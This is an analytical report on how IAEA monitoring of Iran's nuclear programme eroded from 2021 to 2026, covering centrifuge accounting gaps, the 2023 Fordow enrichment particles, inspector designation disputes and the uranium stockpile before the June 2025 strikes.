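Suppose a country's workshops can make between 5 and 15 rotors a day, rates invented here for illustration. If inspectors have no record for 500 days, the workshops could have made anywhere from 2,500 to 7,500 rotors. Each unobserved day widens that range by 10. After four weeks the range would be 140 to 420, a difference of 280 rotors, which is less than two cascades. The IAEA did not explain how it arrived at its limit of three to four weeks, but a short interruption might have been tolerable because it would leave much less uncertainty than a long one.

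When inspectors return, they can narrow the range:

| Evidence | Rotors made | Rotors unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Production rates only | 2,500 to 7,500 | 2,500 to 7,500 |
| Inspectors find 3,000 new rotors in cascades and stores | 3,000 to 7,500 | 0 to 4,500 |
| They also examine 200 broken ones | 3,200 to 7,500 | 0 to 4,300 |
| Purchase records show enough carbon fibre for 6,000 | 3,200 to 6,000 | 0 to 2,800 |

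The counts raise the lower limit on how many rotors the workshops made, since they must have made at least as many as inspectors find. Only records can bring down the upper limit, and the country under inspection keeps those records. In Iran's case, inspectors had already found rotor tubes made from fibre outside the monitored supply, so a fibre ledger from Iran would be weak evidence of the most rotors it could have made.

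If the country declares that it made 3,200 rotors, every line of the table is consistent with that total, but also with 6,000 rotors, 2,800 of them in a hidden plant. At FDD's estimate of an IR-6's output, 2,800 IR-6s could enrich enough natural uranium for about three bombs a year. Inspectors could never tell the two cases apart by counting more at the known sites. They would have to find the hidden plant, or a record that the country had not meant to give them.

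Iran achieved rates not far from those in the example. According to the IAEA, Iran's enrichment plants held 125 full cascades before the strikes of June 2025, 83 of them made up of advanced machines. At about 170 machines each, those 83 cascades held roughly 14,000 advanced centrifuges. Iran already had about 1,000 IR-2ms in storage when the deal began and two smaller research cascades in place before the suspension, so it must have made about 12,500 more, most of them presumably after February 2021. That is about eight a day over the 1,571 days from the suspension to the first Israeli strikes.

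That average counts only the machines that inspectors saw installed, so Iran's real output could have been higher. Production also varied widely. The output reported for Karaj in autumn 2021 works out at under two machines a day. In November 2022, the IAEA wrote that it could not exclude "significantly different" levels of activity after the cameras came down. Earlier production rates were therefore a poor guide to the months without recording.

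### What a new baseline would require

A baseline is a verified starting inventory from which inspectors can measure later changes. The IAEA had one for centrifuge parts in January 2016. From its reports of September and November 2022, a new one would have required roughly the following steps:

1. Iran declares what it has made since February 2021 and hands over all the related records.
2. The IAEA unseals the recordings from February 2021 to June 2022, establishes whether they are complete and unaltered, and compares them with the declarations.
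3. Inspectors test the records in other ways, including short-notice visits under the Additional Protocol.
4. They count the existing machines and parts and put them back under surveillance.

The IAEA expected difficulties even if all of this went well. The Institute for Science and International Security (2022) singled out the months without cameras at Karaj, which by its count lasted until January 2022. It doubted that the IAEA could determine whether Iran had diverted parts from there.

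In November 2022 the Agency still thought it could eventually establish a baseline for future monitoring, though the baseline would be more uncertain the longer it waited. By May 2025 it was reporting that it could not restore continuity of knowledge. Both statements can be true, because inspectors could still agree on a starting figure and monitor every change from then on, but they could not show that the figure included every machine Iran had already made.

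Whether that would be good enough is as much a political question as a technical one. In Reuters' *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog's blind spots*, Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, said in June 2025 that piecing together a baseline might take months but was critical to confidence in any new agreement. In the same article, Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst, saw a significant risk that the picture would stay incomplete even then, and asked whether the United States could accept this. A government could accept more uncertainty about centrifuges if Iran's uranium were also tightly controlled, since the machines are useless without uranium.

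The strikes later that month made the task harder. They hit the workshops in Tehran and Isfahan, and the IAEA found from satellite images that they had also destroyed two buildings at Karaj. They heavily damaged the main enrichment halls at Natanz too. Iran can now account for a missing centrifuge by saying that a bomb destroyed it. To test that claim, inspectors would have to dig through the wreckage of an underground hall and count broken rotors.

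### Heavy water and uranium ore

The Agency also considers its loss of knowledge about heavy water and ore concentrate permanent, although the uncertainty differs for each.

Heavy water is the easier case. Iran says its plant can make at most 20 tonnes a year, which would limit production between the suspension and the strikes of June 2025 to about 86 tonnes. Satellite images narrow this estimate somewhat by showing whether the plant is running. The IAEA used them to establish that it shut down for major maintenance in summer 2022 and stopped operating after the June 2025 attacks. Inspectors could weigh whatever stock Iran showed them, but could not confirm how much Iran had made, used or sent elsewhere. The consequences are limited as long as Iran has no working heavy-water reactor.

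The loss of knowledge about ore concentrate is more troubling because a hidden enrichment plant would need uranium. Even if inspectors could estimate a mill's past output to within 10 percent, four years of production at 40 tonnes a year would leave them unsure about 16 tonnes of concentrate, more than enough for two bombs. They would have no comparable way to estimate imports, and since February 2021 Iran has not told the Agency whether it has obtained any concentrate from abroad.

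### Centrifuges of unknown origin at Fordow

In 2024 inspectors at Fordow watched trucks carry advanced centrifuges into the mountain. Iran had told the IAEA that it would install hundreds more IR-6s there. But the inspectors had no idea where the machines had come from, an official familiar with their work told Reuters on condition of anonymity.

Under the deal's rotor monitoring, inspectors could have traced the parts back to a workshop and compared the delivery with the workshop's recorded output. Without that monitoring, they could only add the new centrifuges to the number installed. They could not tell whether the delivery had emptied a warehouse or taken a small part of its stock, or whether they had ever visited the site where the warehouse was. Fordow had two IR-6 cascades in November 2022 and ten by May 2025.

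Just before the June 2025 strikes, inspectors could see about 20,000 centrifuges installed at Iran's enrichment plants, but they did not know how many others existed. Those others mattered more than the installed ones to a government trying to judge how quickly Iran could rebuild after an attack or equip an undiscovered plant.

### Which measures lasted until 2025

In September 2025 the IAEA published a list of the deal's commitments and the date it had last verified each one. The main entries are below, grouped by date.

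| Commitment | Last verified |
|---|---|
| Centrifuge research | 11 June 2025 |
| Enrichment at the Natanz pilot plant | 11 June 2025 |
| Enrichment at Fordow | 10 June 2025 |
| Enrichment at the main Natanz plant | 27 May 2025 |
| Spent fuel work at three Tehran facilities | 18 to 20 May 2025 |
| Uranium stocks and fuels | 17 May 2025 |
| Arak heavy-water reactor | 14 May 2025 |
| Online enrichment monitor | June 2022 |
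| Centrifuge manufacturing | February 2021 |
| Rotor tube and bellows production | February 2021 |
| Heavy water production | February 2021 |
| Uranium ore concentrate | February 2021 |
| Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1 | February 2021 |
| Ban on weapons design work | February 2021 |
| Access to suspected undeclared sites | Unavailable since February 2021 |

Nearly all the entries dated 2025 were for declared nuclear facilities, which inspectors could visit under the safeguards agreement. Most of the entries that stop in February 2021 depended on the 2015 deal or the Additional Protocol. A 2025 date means that inspectors checked something at that facility, but they may not have been able to do everything the deal had provided for, such as making daily visits.

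The June 2022 date for the enrichment monitor is too late. Inspectors removed the monitor that month, but Iran had been withholding its readings since February 2021. The cameras installed at Isfahan in 2023 do not change the date for rotor production, which is reasonable because the Agency never saw what they recorded.

The strikes of June 2025 ended the visits that the upper half of the table depended on, and inspectors also lost track of the enriched uranium. In November 2025 the board asked the IAEA to report on Iran's inventories of uranium, centrifuges and related equipment. The IAEA could estimate the uranium inventory as of the day the attacks began. But it replied on 4 June 2026 that it could provide no information about Iran's current centrifuge inventory, or about whether Iran had stopped making, assembling and testing centrifuges, because it had lacked access to the workshops since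 February 2021.

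## The undeclared change and the 83.7 percent particles at Fordow

By January 2023 the IAEA had lost the deal's cameras, its enrichment monitor and its right to daily visits. It still had its ordinary rights under the safeguards agreement, and that month it used them to discover that Iran had connected two cascades at Fordow in a way it had not declared. It also found traces of uranium there enriched to 83.7 percent, although Iran had declared a maximum of 60 percent. Inspectors found the changed connection within five days. The laboratory result took up to a month and did not show how much of this uranium Iran had made or whether it had meant to make any.

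### January 2023, step by step

Fordow then had two cascades of 166 IR-6 centrifuges each. The pipework linking the machines in one cascade had modified sub-headers, which let Iran rearrange that cascade more easily. The sequence below comes from the IAEA's *Cascade Interconnection Change at Fordow* (2023) and a quarterly report it issued four weeks later.

- 20 November 2022: Iran declares that it will connect the two cascades and use them to enrich uranium from 5 to 60 percent. Two days later inspectors confirm that it is doing so. The final product comes from the cascade with ordinary pipework.
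- 25 November: The IAEA tells Iran that it will inspect Fordow more often and more intensively.
- 16 January 2023: Inspectors make an unannounced visit. Later that day, by its own account, Iran changes the connection between the cascades.
- 21 January: Inspectors return unannounced and find the new arrangement. The product now comes from the modified cascade.
- 22 January: During a monthly inspection, they take environmental samples at the point where the plant's product is sampled.
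- 23 January: The IAEA writes to Iran that it should have declared the change in advance.
- 25 January: Iran supplies an updated declaration. It supplies another a month later.

Inspectors can make an unannounced visit with as little as two hours' notice. That is probably too little time for an operator to reconnect two cascades and let the gas settle, so the arrangement they found on 21 January was very likely the one Iran had been using.

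Iran made the change within hours of the inspectors' departure, which looks suspicious. But a monthly inspection followed on 22 January, so Iran could not have expected to hide the new arrangement for long unless it planned to switch back first.

### The breach and Iran's denial

Article 45 of the safeguards agreement required Iran to report the change before making it. The IAEA's methods at Fordow depend on the declared design. The agency wrote that the undeclared change undermined its ability to adjust those methods.

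Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, called the report "incorrect" and said the inspector had realised the mistake, according to Crisis Group. Iran's foreign ministry argued that the November declaration already covered every mode of operation, according to World Nuclear News' *Four nations call on Iran to comply with its obligations*. That argument is hard to reconcile with Iran's decision to supply a new declaration on 25 January instead of pointing to the relevant page of the November one. The IAEA also repeated its finding in later reports, which it probably would not have done if its inspector had withdrawn it.

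On 1 February 2023, the IAEA wrote to Iran to demand a further increase in inspections at Fordow. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States supported the IAEA two days later in the German Federal Foreign Office's *Statement by France, Germany, the United Kingdom, and the United States* (2023). Iran agreed to the increase on 23 February, but it barred several experienced inspectors that September.

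### How swipe sampling works

Small amounts of UF6 escape when workers at an enrichment plant connect a cylinder or open a line. The gas reacts with moisture in the air to form solid particles, many about a thousandth of a millimetre across, which settle on nearby surfaces. Each particle keeps the enrichment level of the gas it came from.

An inspector in clean gloves collects dust by wiping a surface with a cotton cloth from a sealed kit, then double-bags the cloth to keep out uranium from elsewhere. Laboratory staff search the dust for uranium particles and analyse them one at a time in a mass spectrometer. In one common type, a beam of ions knocks atoms off the particle. A magnet then bends the path of the lighter U-235 more sharply than that of U-238, so the instrument can count the two separately. A particle weighing a few trillionths of a gram contains roughly ten billion uranium atoms,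 enough for a reliable ratio.

Analysing particles individually matters because an average would hide the unusual ones. If one particle in a hundred came from gas at 83.7 percent and the rest from gas at 60 percent, the cloth would average about 60.2 percent, which would not attract attention.

### What the particles proved

The result showed that uranium enriched to 83.7 percent had existed at some point and had left traces at Fordow. Particles can arrive on equipment from elsewhere, as earlier ones had on imported centrifuge parts, but Iran attributed these to its own enrichment process. The level was close to weapons grade. Enriching uranium from 60 to 83.7 percent removes about five-sixths of the U-238 that must be removed to reach 90 percent.

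Inspectors could not tell from the particles how much gas had been enriched to that level, because one gram of UF6 contains enough uranium for more than a hundred billion of them. They also could not date the particles, which could have formed at any time since Iran began making highly enriched uranium at the plant.

Production figures limit how much 83.7 percent material Fordow could have made. The IAEA reported Iran's estimate that the plant had produced 18.9 kg of UF6 enriched up to 60 percent between late November and 11 February, or about 0.23 kg a day. If all the gas produced from 16 to 22 January had been at 83.7 percent, it would have contained about 0.8 kg of U-235, roughly 3 percent of a significant quantity. The concern was therefore less about the material than about whether Iran was practising enrichment to that level.

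### Accident or trial run

Iran replied to the IAEA on 20 February that "unintended fluctuations in enrichment levels may have occurred". It said this could have happened when it began 60 percent production in November 2022 or when it replaced a feed cylinder.

Both are physically plausible. The enrichment level at the top of a cascade depends on how quickly the operator draws off the product. If the flow slows while the centrifuges keep spinning, the gas spends longer being separated and its enrichment rises. That can happen when the feed is interrupted or during start-up, before the operator has balanced the flows. Spikes occur in enrichment plants, though this one was relatively large, according to VOA's *IAEA Report Says Discussions with Iran About Near-Weapons-Grade Enrichment Ongoing*.

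The best evidence for an accident came from the product cylinder. Iran had been filling the same cylinder since November, and inspectors sampled its contents on 26 February. Within two days, the IAEA had confirmed that the uranium was still enriched to no more than 60 percent. The plant had by then produced at least 19.2 kg of UF6 at that level. If 1 kg of it had been at 83.7 percent and the rest at exactly 60, the mixture would have averaged about 61.2 percent, which a laboratory would easily have noticed. A hundred grams would have raised the average by only 0.1 percentage points. The IAEA did not publish the exact level, so a small quantity could have been mixed into product slightly below 60 percent without being detected.

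The case for a deliberate act is mostly circumstantial. Iran had changed the connection without notice, just after an inspection, and was drawing its product from the cascade easiest to rearrange. Its explanation also did not mention the January change, although the IAEA noted that it had identified the particles after that change.

An operator could have tested whether these cascades could approach weapons grade without keeping the product, by running them at a higher enrichment level for a few hours and letting the gas mix with the rest. The cylinder would then have looked the same as after an accident. Still, Fordow was a poor place for a secret trial, because inspectors came often and took samples of this kind. An accident is the simpler explanation, but the evidence against a short trial is much weaker than the evidence against a hidden stock.

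### How the IAEA closed the matter

Iran gave the IAEA operating data at several meetings between 22 February and 19 March, and the Agency compared them with its own measurements. On 30 March it wrote to Iran that the information was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation and that it had no further questions "at that stage". The IAEA reported this to its board on 31 May. It added that it had found no sign of Iran collecting uranium above 60 percent at Fordow, but could rule out diversion only after evaluating the annual inventory check that inspectors had carried out around the start of May.

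By September the initial results of that evaluation had shown no diversion, and the IAEA wrote that it had "accepted" Iran's explanation. In November it went back to the more cautious wording "not inconsistent".

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2023) argued that the IAEA had used the double negative before when it lacked the basis to confirm a state's account, and that the IAEA might reopen the question. It also objected that the IAEA had given no details of its findings and had not reported whether it checked Iran's data for falsification. The complaint is fair, because outsiders cannot assess the evidence that settled the matter. The inventory check, at least, did not depend only on Iran's account of the fluctuation.

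Britain, France and Germany were not reassured either, and at the board's next meeting they called the particles "grossly inconsistent" with the declared enrichment level, according to the UK government's *Safeguards agreement with Iran*. That description was accurate whatever had caused the particles. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, accused the IAEA of capitulating to Iranian pressure, though he was apparently referring to its decision on Marivan, the suspected explosives test site, according to Iran International.

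### What a continuous monitor would have shown

Fordow had no enrichment monitor in January 2023, because the deal had banned enrichment there. A monitor on the product pipe could have shown when the enrichment level rose, how long it stayed high and whether this had happened before, none of which inspectors could learn from the particles. They could then have compared the times with Iran's record of cylinder changes. A single peak during a cylinder change would have supported Iran's account, while several hours at a steady 83 percent would have been very hard to explain as a fluctuation.

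A monitor like the one at Natanz could easily have detected a long spike. A reading of 83.7 percent is about 40 percent higher than one of 60, and the errors in the Oak Ridge tests were no more than 7 percent. A short spike would have been harder to detect. If the gas had been at 83.7 percent for one minute and at 60 for the other nine, a ten-minute reading would have averaged 62.4 percent, which is within the normal margin of error. Start-up, one of the two occasions Iran suggested for the spike, is also when the gas pressure is likely to be low and the readings least reliable.

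How soon the IAEA knew would have depended on its access to the data. With a live connection, it could have seen a long spike the same day. If inspectors had to read the instrument at the plant, they could have done so on 21 January, up to a month before the swipe results. Under the terms Iran imposed at Natanz in 2021, they would not have seen the data at all.

The monitor might have missed the undeclared connection altogether. If the product had stayed at 60 percent, the reading would not have changed.

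The IAEA argued in February 2023 that the episode proved it could detect and report changes "in a timely manner". Arms Control Today's *Iran Agrees to Increase Nuclear Transparency* said the same events highlighted the risk of limited monitoring. Whether detection is timely depends on how quickly a country can make enough material for a bomb. That June the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran could do so in 12 days, using three or four advanced cascades and about a third of its 60 percent stock. The five days between the January visits were well within that period, but a laboratory result that took a month would have come too late. Inspectors would have had other warning signs, such as missing cylinders of 60 percent material, if Iran let them in.

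The Agency added its new enrichment monitors that spring to shorten the delay. A senior diplomat said they covered the only lines enriching to 60 percent, Iran International reported. Grossi told journalists that the monitors would detect "another oscillation" in "real-time", but they were still not in regular service in September. Inspectors had confirmed on 6 June that Iran had gone back to the earlier connection between the cascades.

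### The announced change of December 2024

Iran told the IAEA about its next major change at Fordow in advance. On 2 December 2024 it said that it would feed the two IR-6 cascades with uranium enriched to 20 percent instead of 5 percent, and would still produce 60 percent material. The IAEA asked Iran the same day to wait until the Agency had worked out and applied the extra safeguards this would require.

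Inspectors found Iran preparing to install additional pipework on 3 December, and Iran went ahead and began using the new feed on 5 December, according to Albright and Burkhard's *IAEA's December 6th Update on Iran* (2024). However, it agreed to temporary extra checks in the meantime.

In a note published by the IAEA, Iran argued that it had given sufficient notice and that the change was not significant, because the enrichment level, the number of cascades and their total capacity stayed the same. It also called the request to wait inconsistent with the safeguards agreement and said the Agency had later withdrawn it. Iran had a point about the request, since a duty to give notice does not require a state to wait for permission. But the rule exists so that inspectors can adapt their methods before a change, and three days gave them little time.

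Iran's claim that the change was insignificant is much weaker. Producing 1 kg of 60 percent enriched uranium takes about 17 separative work units (SWU) from 5 percent feed, if the waste contains 2 percent U-235, and about 4 SWU from 20 percent feed, if the waste contains 5 percent. The same centrifuges can make roughly four times as much 60 percent uranium from the 20 percent feed. Albright and Burkhard used this ratio for a cautious estimate of 25 kg a month, and calculated about 35 kg for cascades working ideally. The IAEA's figure was more than 34 kg.

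Within days, Iran accepted the IAEA's request to "increase the frequency and intensity" of its safeguards at Fordow (Murphy, 2024, *Iran Accepts Tougher Oversight at Fordow Enrichment Plant, IAEA Reports*). Murphy put the plant's previous output at 5 to 7 kg a month. Eslami said it was "natural" for inspections to increase with capacity (Dawn, *Iran confirms increase in IAEA nuclear inspections*).

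Production came close to the ideal figure. From 8 February to 16 May 2025, the IAEA recorded 166.6 kg of UF6 enriched up to 60 percent at Fordow, equivalent to about 35 kg of uranium a month. Each month's output contained about 21 kg of U-235, more than four-fifths of a significant quantity. The undeclared change of January 2023 had involved at most a tiny fraction of that amount. Prior notice made the new operation easier to inspect but did not limit how much material Iran could accumulate.

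Albright and Burkhard warned that Iran could also adjust the same cascades, without changing the feed, to produce 10 to 11 kg of weapon-grade uranium a month. Inspectors therefore had to watch the enrichment level as well as the quantity. By May 2025 they had verified all 432.3 kg of UF6 enriched up to 60 percent that Fordow had made since November 2022.

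## Iran's control over who may inspect

An IAEA inspector, a Russian enrichment expert, noticed the undeclared change at Fordow in January 2023. Iran barred the inspector later that year, according to diplomats quoted in VOA's *Iran's Barring of Inspectors Is Serious Blow to IAEA's Work, Grossi Says* (2023). The safeguards agreement lets Iran refuse any individual inspector. Iran used this power several times between 2019 and 2025, and the IAEA lost much of its expertise on enrichment in Iran as a result.

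### The designation rule

No IAEA employee can inspect Iran's nuclear facilities without Iran's consent. The safeguards agreement, in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), calls the approval of an inspector "designation". It works as follows:

1. The IAEA's director general sends Iran the person's name, qualifications, nationality and grade.
2. Iran has 30 days to accept or refuse.
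3. If Iran accepts, the director general can designate the inspector, and Iran has to issue any visa as quickly as possible.
4. Iran can still object at any later time. The IAEA then has to withdraw the designation and propose someone else.

Iran does not have to give a reason for refusing an inspector. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the IAEA's board for "appropriate action". The agreement does not specify how many refusals are too many or what the board should do about them.

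The rule protects the state under inspection. Inspectors enter sensitive plants, learn industrial secrets and have legal immunity, so a government that suspects one of spying can do little except send that person away. In 1999 US officials acknowledged that American spies had worked undercover on UN weapons inspection teams in Iraq, though these were not IAEA teams.

A government can use its right to refuse inspectors to remove those most likely to notice something wrong. Each refusal is lawful by itself, but together they can leave a team that can weigh cylinders yet would miss a rearranged cascade. The agreement also requires Iran to help inspectors do their work effectively, so a campaign of refusals could arguably breach it. That would be hard to prove because Iran never has to explain its refusals.

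### The inspector stopped at Natanz in 2019

On 28 October 2019, security staff at Natanz refused to let an IAEA inspector in. Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's ambassador to the Agency, said that a detector for nitrates, which some explosives contain, had repeatedly gone off for her and nobody else. While waiting for a female employee to search her, she went to the bathroom, and afterwards she no longer tested positive. Iran took samples from the bathroom and seized her handbag, according to The Peninsula.

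Reuters reported that Iran had also held the inspector and taken her travel documents, in what appeared to be the first such incident since the 2015 deal (Middle East Eye). Iran cancelled her accreditation. The IAEA confirmed that Iran had briefly stopped her from leaving the country, which the agency's acting head, Cornel Feruta, called "not acceptable" (Space Daily). The agency also said it disagreed with Iran's account of what had happened.

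The public statements do not show which account is right. Fertilisers and some medicines also contain nitrates, so an alarm is weak evidence that someone was carrying explosives. Even if the alarm was false, Iran was entitled to end her designation. Stopping her from leaving was more serious because she had immunity. According to Crisis Group, Gharibabadi said Iran had security concerns and did not intend to violate inspectors' immunity.

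### The withdrawals of September 2023

On 16 September 2023 Iran told the IAEA that it was withdrawing the designations of several inspectors. In the *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (Grossi, 2023), Rafael Grossi described them as among the Agency's most experienced experts, with "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". He condemned the decision as disproportionate and unprecedented, but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it.

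The IAEA would not say how many inspectors Iran had barred, but one diplomat told Reuters there were eight, all French or German. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in October that they came from "three European countries" that had shown "harsh political behaviors", the IAEA reported. He also accused the inspectors of having "politically oriented agendas", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*. He did not identify any misconduct by an inspector in either remark.

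Press TV's *US, E3 misused IAEA to achieve own political objectives* (2023) reported that Iran's foreign ministry had accused the United States, Britain, France and Germany of misusing the Agency for political ends. Two days before the withdrawals, the three European governments had announced that they would keep sanctions due to end that October under the deal.

The *U.S. Statement, Agenda Item 4, IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* pointed to a different motive, noting that Iran had begun barring inspectors after the Agency detected the undeclared change at Fordow. Neither explanation fits every case. Anger at European governments would not explain why Iran barred the Russian inspector who had found the change. The discovery at Fordow gives Iran a motive for barring the Agency's other enrichment experts, but does not explain why it waited eight months to do so. Iran may have had both reasons.

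Grossi objected particularly to Iran excluding inspectors because of their governments' statements, calling this "extreme and unjustified". By this reasoning, a French inspector could lose access to Natanz because of a French diplomat's speech. On 31 October he warned Eslami that the withdrawals risked impeding inspections, which would be grounds for referring the matter to the board. Eslami replied that the warning had no legal basis but that he was "exploring possibilities" to address Grossi's request. The board took no action that month.

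### What the number of inspectors hides

The deal's nuclear annex called for Iran to increase the number of designated inspectors to between 130 and 150 within nine months, and to generally accept inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, which included France and Germany. The IAEA had 124 designated inspectors in May 2025 and 122 in September 2025, only slightly below that range.

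In 2023 the Agency had more than 100 inspectors designated for Iran, but that total doesn't distinguish enrichment experts from newly trained inspectors. The diplomat who put the number barred at eight said only one enrichment expert remained on the team. If the eight and the Russian were all enrichment experts, as the reports suggest, Iran had removed nine of the ten enrichment experts while cutting the total number of inspectors by less than a tenth.

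Grossi's figures support this. He said the September withdrawals and the earlier one had removed about a third of the Agency's "core group" for Iran. If that third was nine people, the core group had about 27 members, and most of the remaining 18 must have specialised in something other than enrichment.

The shortage of experts mattered because Iran was enriching uranium at Fordow and at two plants at Natanz, and one expert could be at only one of them on any given day. Other inspectors could still read seals, take samples and weigh cylinders, but they would have been less likely to notice an unfamiliar arrangement of pipes, especially if they had not seen the plant before.

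Replacing the experts was difficult. A senior diplomat told Reuters that probably fewer than five others with the necessary knowledge were available, because few countries have it and those that do are reluctant to release their specialists. France and Germany both have enrichment plants, so barring their nationals further reduced the number of candidates. Any new expert would also have had to get to know the Iranian plants, which the barred inspectors had visited for years. Approving eight inspectors from other fields would therefore have restored the team's size but not its ability to inspect a cascade.

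### The offer of late 2024

On 5 June 2024 the IAEA's board called on Iran to reverse the withdrawals. Eslami replied the next day that Iran's position "will remain as it is", according to the IAEA. When Grossi visited Tehran that November, Iran agreed to consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors.

In a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany, the UK government (2024) responded that the offer lacked clarity and might not fully make up for the lost expertise. Iran had promised only to consider four inspectors, fewer than half of the nine it had reportedly barred. Still, if all four had been enrichment experts, the team would have grown from one such expert to five.

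On 21 November the board adopted a resolution asking Grossi for a comprehensive assessment of Iran's undeclared sites. Following the offer, the Agency proposed the four inspectors on 12 December, and Iran refused them four days later. According to the IAEA, Iran's letter cited developments before the board meeting that had compromised "the joint efforts by Iran and the Agency". Iran did not object to the four as individuals, which suggests that it was using their approval as leverage.

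When Iran agreed that month to tougher inspections at Fordow, the Agency therefore gained more visits to the plant but no new experts to carry them out.

### The papers from Fordow in 2025

Iran withdrew inspector designations in 2025 over documents taken from Fordow. After an inspection on 14 May, two inspectors took some pages of the plant's design information questionnaire to Vienna instead of leaving them in the IAEA's working space at the site. The Agency returned the pages on 26 May and told Iran the next day that it regretted the oversight.

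The safeguards agreement lets Iran ask that inspectors examine particularly sensitive design information only on Iranian premises. That may be why the pages were supposed to stay at Fordow. The IAEA acknowledged that the pages described part of the plant's interior but maintained that nothing in them compromised its security.

The Israeli attacks began 18 days after the IAEA returned the papers, and the United States later bombed Fordow. Iran objected to the two inspectors on 14 August, 11 weeks after the IAEA's letter of regret, saying they had breached the safeguards agreement. The IAEA called the withdrawal of their designations unjustified because it saw no breach of confidentiality.

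The timing makes Iran's reaction easier to understand, since a description of an underground plant's interior was far more sensitive after the bombing than before. It does not show that anyone used the pages to plan an attack. Iran had a better case here than it did for the 2023 withdrawals, because the inspectors had made a real mistake. The loss of two inspectors would explain why the total fell from 124 to 122, although the Agency did not give a reason.

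### Accusations of spying

In late June 2025, after the strikes began, the hardline Iranian newspaper Kayhan called Grossi an Israeli spy and wrote that he should be tried and executed if he came to Iran. Britain, France and Germany condemned the threats against him. Iran's ambassador to the UN denied that there was any threat to Grossi or the inspectors. By the end of June the Agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors, citing the danger from the military attacks.

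Iranian officials and media have also accused the Agency of giving the names of nuclear scientists to Israel, which they blame for the scientists' killings. A leak is possible, but Israel did not need one to learn the most important names. The Security Council listed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in a sanctions resolution in 2007, 13 years before his assassination, and Israel has had Iran's own files on the Amad Plan since 2018.

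Iran had stronger grounds to worry about sabotage. In a letter to Grossi quoted by The Iran Primer, Gharibabadi called the April 2021 explosion at Natanz "nuclear terrorism". Iran later suspected that saboteurs had used IAEA cameras to attack the Karaj workshop. In 2026 the United States offered a reward for information about Iran's nuclear programme, which gave people with access to the sites another incentive to talk.

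### Confidentiality and its limits

The safeguards agreement forbids the IAEA to share what it learns from inspections, with a few exceptions. It can give specific information to the board and to staff who need it for their work, but only as far as the Agency's duties require. Some information still reaches Iran's enemies, because the United States sits on the 35-member board. It had lawfully received reports describing what inspectors found at Fordow before it bombed the site.

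Much of that information then becomes public. In a note carried by IRNA (2014), Iran complained that the Agency should not have published the confidential technical details in its reports. Journalists also obtain reports before their official release. An AFP story on SpaceWar quoted a confidential report in which Grossi criticized the 2023 withdrawals. Barring eight inspectors addressed neither problem, because the Agency would still have sent its reports to the board.

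Iran's fear that inspections help attackers choose targets is harder to answer. Inspectors were at the Natanz pilot plant on 11 June 2025, two days before the attacks began. However, the Agency had also arranged to examine Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June, and it is unlikely to have planned to send its own staff there that day if it had known about the attacks. This is evidence against the Agency as a whole having helped to plan them, although one person could still have leaked information.

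By September 2026 Iran's argument against access had come to apply to all inspectors. Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, told the board that the attacks had made safe access to the bombed plants "materially impossible" and noted that the Agency itself had withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons. According to Murphy, four Western governments replied in November 2026 that inspectors had long been ready to return and that no technical obstacle remained. Iran had also passed a law in July 2025 suspending cooperation with the Agency, and even a designated inspector could no longer expect to enter an enrichment plant.

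### Possible remedies

Limiting refusals would be one way to prevent abuse. If Iran could withdraw no more than two designations a year, removing nine experts would take more than four years, giving the Agency time to train successors. Requiring six months' notice would also help, because a departing expert could take a replacement through the plants. However, a state that really suspected an inspector of spying would want that person out immediately. An exception for such cases would need some independent check, or Iran could invoke it every time.

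The Chemical Weapons Convention already contains a narrower limit. Once a state has been notified of an inspection, it cannot have designated inspectors removed from the team for that visit. A similar rule would stop last-minute refusals, but it would not have prevented Iran from withdrawing inspectors' designations in September 2023, because those withdrawals were not tied to a particular inspection.

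A larger approved pool would make each refusal less damaging, but only if it included more enrichment experts. Adding 50 inspectors without that background would take the total well above the deal's target without easing the shortage. The IAEA would have to persuade more governments, preferably many, to lend specialists, so that a dispute with one or two countries could not remove the whole team. It could also set a minimum for each specialty, such as six enrichment experts designated at all times, and report any shortfall to the board.

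Iran would have to agree to any binding limit on its refusals of inspectors, because neither side can amend the safeguards agreement alone. But under the existing agreement, Grossi could formally refer repeated refusals to the board, or the Agency could take a dispute over the agreement's meaning to a three-member tribunal, whose decision would be binding. A tribunal could consider whether barring people by nationality is compatible with Iran's duty to cooperate. The Agency might lose, though, because the agreement gives Iran a broad right to object.

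The IAEA does not need Iran's consent to give other work to an expert who loses their designation. The expert can no longer inspect in Iran, but the agreement does not prevent them from analysing samples and records in Vienna or training the inspectors who go. Colleagues could bring back detailed notes on the pipework for the expert to compare with earlier ones. This would preserve some of the team's knowledge, though the expert could study only what the inspectors had thought to record.

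## Accounting for the enriched uranium after the June 2025 strikes

Until June 2025 the IAEA still knew how much enriched uranium Iran had, although it had lost track of the centrifuges. It lost track of the uranium too after Israel and the United States bombed the plants where Iran made and stored it. By November 2026 inspectors had not seen Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium for 17 months, and Iran had not told them where it was.

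### The stock on 13 June 2025

Before the strikes, inspectors tracked the uranium mainly through the steel cylinders in which Iran collected the gas from its cascades. Iran declared the cylinders' contents, and inspectors then weighed and sampled them. This work continued after February 2021 under the safeguards agreement.

The IAEA estimated the stock on 13 June, the day the attacks began, without measuring it. The estimate used information that Iran had supplied, inspectors' checks between 17 May and 12 June, and estimates of recent output based on how the plants had operated before. The total was 9,874.9 kg of uranium, 627.3 kg more than in the previous quarterly report. The total included 834.4 kg in forms other than UF6, such as fuel. The rest was UF6, divided as follows.

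| Enrichment level | Uranium (kg) | Change since previous report (kg) | Maximum U-235 content (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 percent | 2,391.1 | +169.7 | 47.8 |
| Up to 5 percent | 6,024.4 | +515.6 | 301.2 |
| Up to 20 percent | 184.1 | −90.4 | 36.8 |
| Up to 60 percent | 440.9 | +32.3 | 264.5 |
| All UF6 | 9,040.5 | +627.3 | 650.3 |

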